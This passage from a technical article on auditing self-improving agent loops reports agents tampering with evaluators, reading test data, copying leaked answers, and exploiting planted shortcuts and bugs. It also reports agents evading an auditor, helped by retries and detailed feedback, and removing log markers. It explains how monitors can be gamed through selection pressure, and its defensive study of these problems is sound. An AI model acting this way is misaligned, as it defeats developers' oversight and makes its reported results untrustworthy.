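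An audit also needs complete records. The published ADAS runs don't contain enough information to link each version of the agent to its parent, so Wang and colleagues couldn't trace whether suspect edits persisted in later versions. A loop should save every version's code, parent and scores somewhere the agent can't write to.

### Fingerprints and trusted scores

A program can check some records without a language model. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks and monitored the agents for tampering with the evaluator and for reading test data during training. They hashed the evaluation code, producing a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. They also logged which files the training program opened and compared the reported score with a trusted one.

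Atinafu and Cohen classed runs in which the scores differed as inconclusive unless the fingerprint or file log also showed a problem. In 11 of 240 control runs with an editable evaluator, the scores differed even though the agent had changed nothing.

None of the 960 control runs caused a false alarm. But the control agent made no edits, so this doesn't show that the method can tell harmless edits from bad ones. Wang and colleagues used matched edits, which are a much harder test.

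When language models tried to improve the score without being told to cheat, they attempted to tamper with the evaluator in half of the runs. This figure needs caution because it counts any edit to the main evaluation file as tampering, and because the two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, are small and old. Each model ran equally often in two agent designs, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did.

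The results on prevention are clearer. Against scripted attacks, scoring every run with a clean copy of the evaluator stopped tampering but still let the attacker read the test data. Blocking access to the test data prevented that but still allowed tampering, so only the two defenses together stopped both attacks. For the language-model agents, clean scoring increased the median running time by roughly 25–31%.

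Like isolation, these checks don't fix incomplete tests. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for checking an evaluation's boundaries, notes that an agent can stay within all of them and still exploit a weak criterion.

### Canary cases

Wahi discovered that agents were copying saved answers by noticing that the runs that scored 100% had passed the faulty contract case, where the expected answer was to report an ordinary full stop as a violation. Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canary cases, in the test suites. They are named after canary tokens in computer security, which are fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In Wahi's system, a score of 100% triggers an audit for leaked answers before the loop can accept the result.

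Canary cases are most useful in small suites, where an honest agent can get a perfect score by luck. Without access to saved answers, Wahi's agent for policy placement passed 88.9% of its nine cases. If that is its true pass rate and the cases are independent, it would pass all nine about a third of the time. In the contract suite, the pass rate without saved answers was 68.1%. By the same calculation, the chance of honestly passing all 47 cases would be about one in 70 million, so a perfect score would be suspicious even without a canary.

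It would be safer to trigger the alarm whenever an agent passes the canary, whatever its total score. An agent that copies every answer but makes one formatting error scores 46 out of 47, which does not trigger Wahi's alarm. The evaluator should also leave the canary out of the fitness signal, or the loop will reward agents for passing it.

A canary's expected answer must be hard to produce by accident. A yes-or-no canary is useless because an honest agent could guess the answer. In the full stop case, an agent that flags every punctuation mark might give the expected answer without having seen it. An arbitrary string of characters would work better if it still looks like an ordinary answer for that suite.

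A canary can reveal leaked answers even if the developer doesn't know how the agent got them. But it doesn't detect an agent that flatters an LLM judge, because using phrases the judge favours doesn't give the agent the canary's answer. It also doesn't detect an agent that stays silent, because an honest agent fails the canary too. Wahi acknowledges that an agent could recognise the canary and fail it on purpose, although this hasn't been observed in the system. A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can also help reveal agents that have memorised the visible tests.

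### Tests with planted shortcuts

A developer can also test whether an agent takes shortcuts when they are available. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text-based games and planted shortcuts in it. Depending on the game, the agent could read a hidden solution, exploit a bug in the rules, or read or edit its opponent's instructions. The environment automatically records when the agent uses a shortcut, so nobody has to judge the transcript.

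Across 12 models and 21 games, the hack rate averaged 17.2% over three-game sessions. By type of shortcut, it ranged from 3.8% for editing the opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug. GPT-5.4-mini never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 40% of the relevant sessions. Avoiding one shortcut is therefore poor evidence that an agent will avoid others.

Roth and colleagues also found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models tested but didn't eliminate them. In a separate experiment, three models played a word game and kept their memory between rounds, and a model that had hacked once almost always did it again. An agent that passes its memory to later versions might pass on a hack in the same way, though the study didn't test this.

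These figures measure how often models used the planted shortcuts, not how often an auditor detects tampering. Researchers could measure detection in the same environments by comparing an auditor's verdicts with the automatic records. Some recorded hacks may be accidental, since an agent can open a file while exploring or trigger a bug by mistake.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line tasks, which are closer to a coding agent's work. *BAITBENCH* also plants shortcuts, but uses two LLM judges to decide whether an agent took them. Its overall rate was 57.1%, but the two averages aren't comparable because the tasks and shortcuts differ.

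A developer could run the starting agent and the final one through an environment with planted shortcuts. If the final agent takes more of them, the loop may have selected for that behaviour. The developer should keep the result out of the fitness signal, or the loop may select for agents that avoid only the planted shortcuts.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the developer should keep all the evidence while doing so. A sensible procedure is:

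1. Stop using the flagged version and its descendants as parents, and save their code and records.
2. Score the flagged version and its parent again with an untouched copy of the evaluator in a clean sandbox.
3. Follow the parent links back to the first version that contains the suspect edit.
4. If the edit is bad, discard that version and all its descendants, then continue from an earlier one.

The clean evaluator may give every version a lower score, so the parent has to be scored as well. If the child no longer beats the parent, its original score was probably false or due to luck. Even if it does, someone has to read the edit, because an instruction to skip security checks is unacceptable even when it doesn't affect the score.

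Branches that don't descend from the bad version can stay, although they may have had fewer turns because of its false score. *L3M* (2026), a system for running self-improving agents, similarly removes an agent's whole subtree when it retires the agent.

Tracing parent links can miss some of the damage, because a bad instruction can spread to unrelated branches if agents share memory or learn from each other's logs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a recovery covers only the descendants somebody has found. It recommends reporting which descendants the developer repaired and tested, and which remain out of reach.

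Discarding every descendant can mean losing most of the archive, because by the eightieth turn most of its agents may carry an edit from the eighth. The developer can instead remove the bad edit from a promising descendant and test it again, but this can fail if later code depends on the edit. In *EvoUndo* (2026), 197 of 600 self-modification tasks produced changes that improved an agent's abilities but failed a recovery test, and standard repeated repair fixed none of them. EvoUndo's own methods recovered many of these cases. Even after a successful repair, the developer should treat the agent as a new version and evaluate it from scratch.

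Few systems make this easy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. *Exo* (2026) is a promising design in which an agent can edit its own code but needs a separate program, called the guardian, to activate the new version. Rolling back restores the old code and keeps the original execution record, which preserves the evidence. But by default the guardian checks only that the new code builds, so it wouldn't stop an edit like node 114's removal of the log markers.

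*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording each self-modification as an event, so that a developer can replay a run from just before the change and see where behaviour diverged. The paper doesn't test this on a self-improving agent. Rolling back files also can't undo a web request or retrieve data that has already left the machine, which is another reason to run untested versions in a sandbox without internet access.

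### Why the auditor shouldn't set the score

If a developer subtracts an automatic auditor's findings from the fitness signal, the auditor becomes another LLM judge for the loop to optimise against. An agent can also get a perfect score on a count of findings just by making no edits.

Rejecting flagged versions is safer than giving them a lower score, but it still creates selection pressure. Suppose Luna always catches three kinds of bad edit and always misses a fourth. If the loop rejects everything Luna flags, only bad edits of the fourth kind will remain, and later versions will inherit them. Luna's findings will fall to zero, although tampering continues.

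An agent that can retry is more likely to get a bad edit past the auditor. If each bad edit has an independent 25% chance of passing, an agent that tries five different edits has about a 76% chance of getting at least one through. Detailed feedback on failed attempts may help it succeed sooner. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* describes an experiment in which agents were instructed to evade review. With detailed feedback, 40.5% of model-task pairs eventually produced an evasion, compared with 20.3% when the agents learned only that their attempt had failed.

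A developer can still use the auditor to stop a run and call in a person. The agent shouldn't see the auditor's reasons, and the loop shouldn't automatically send a rejected edit back for rewording. It also makes sense to keep a second auditor, preferably from another company, that has no role in selection and examines only the final agent and its ancestors. If the second auditor finds many problems that the first one missed, the loop has probably selected for edits that the first one can't detect.
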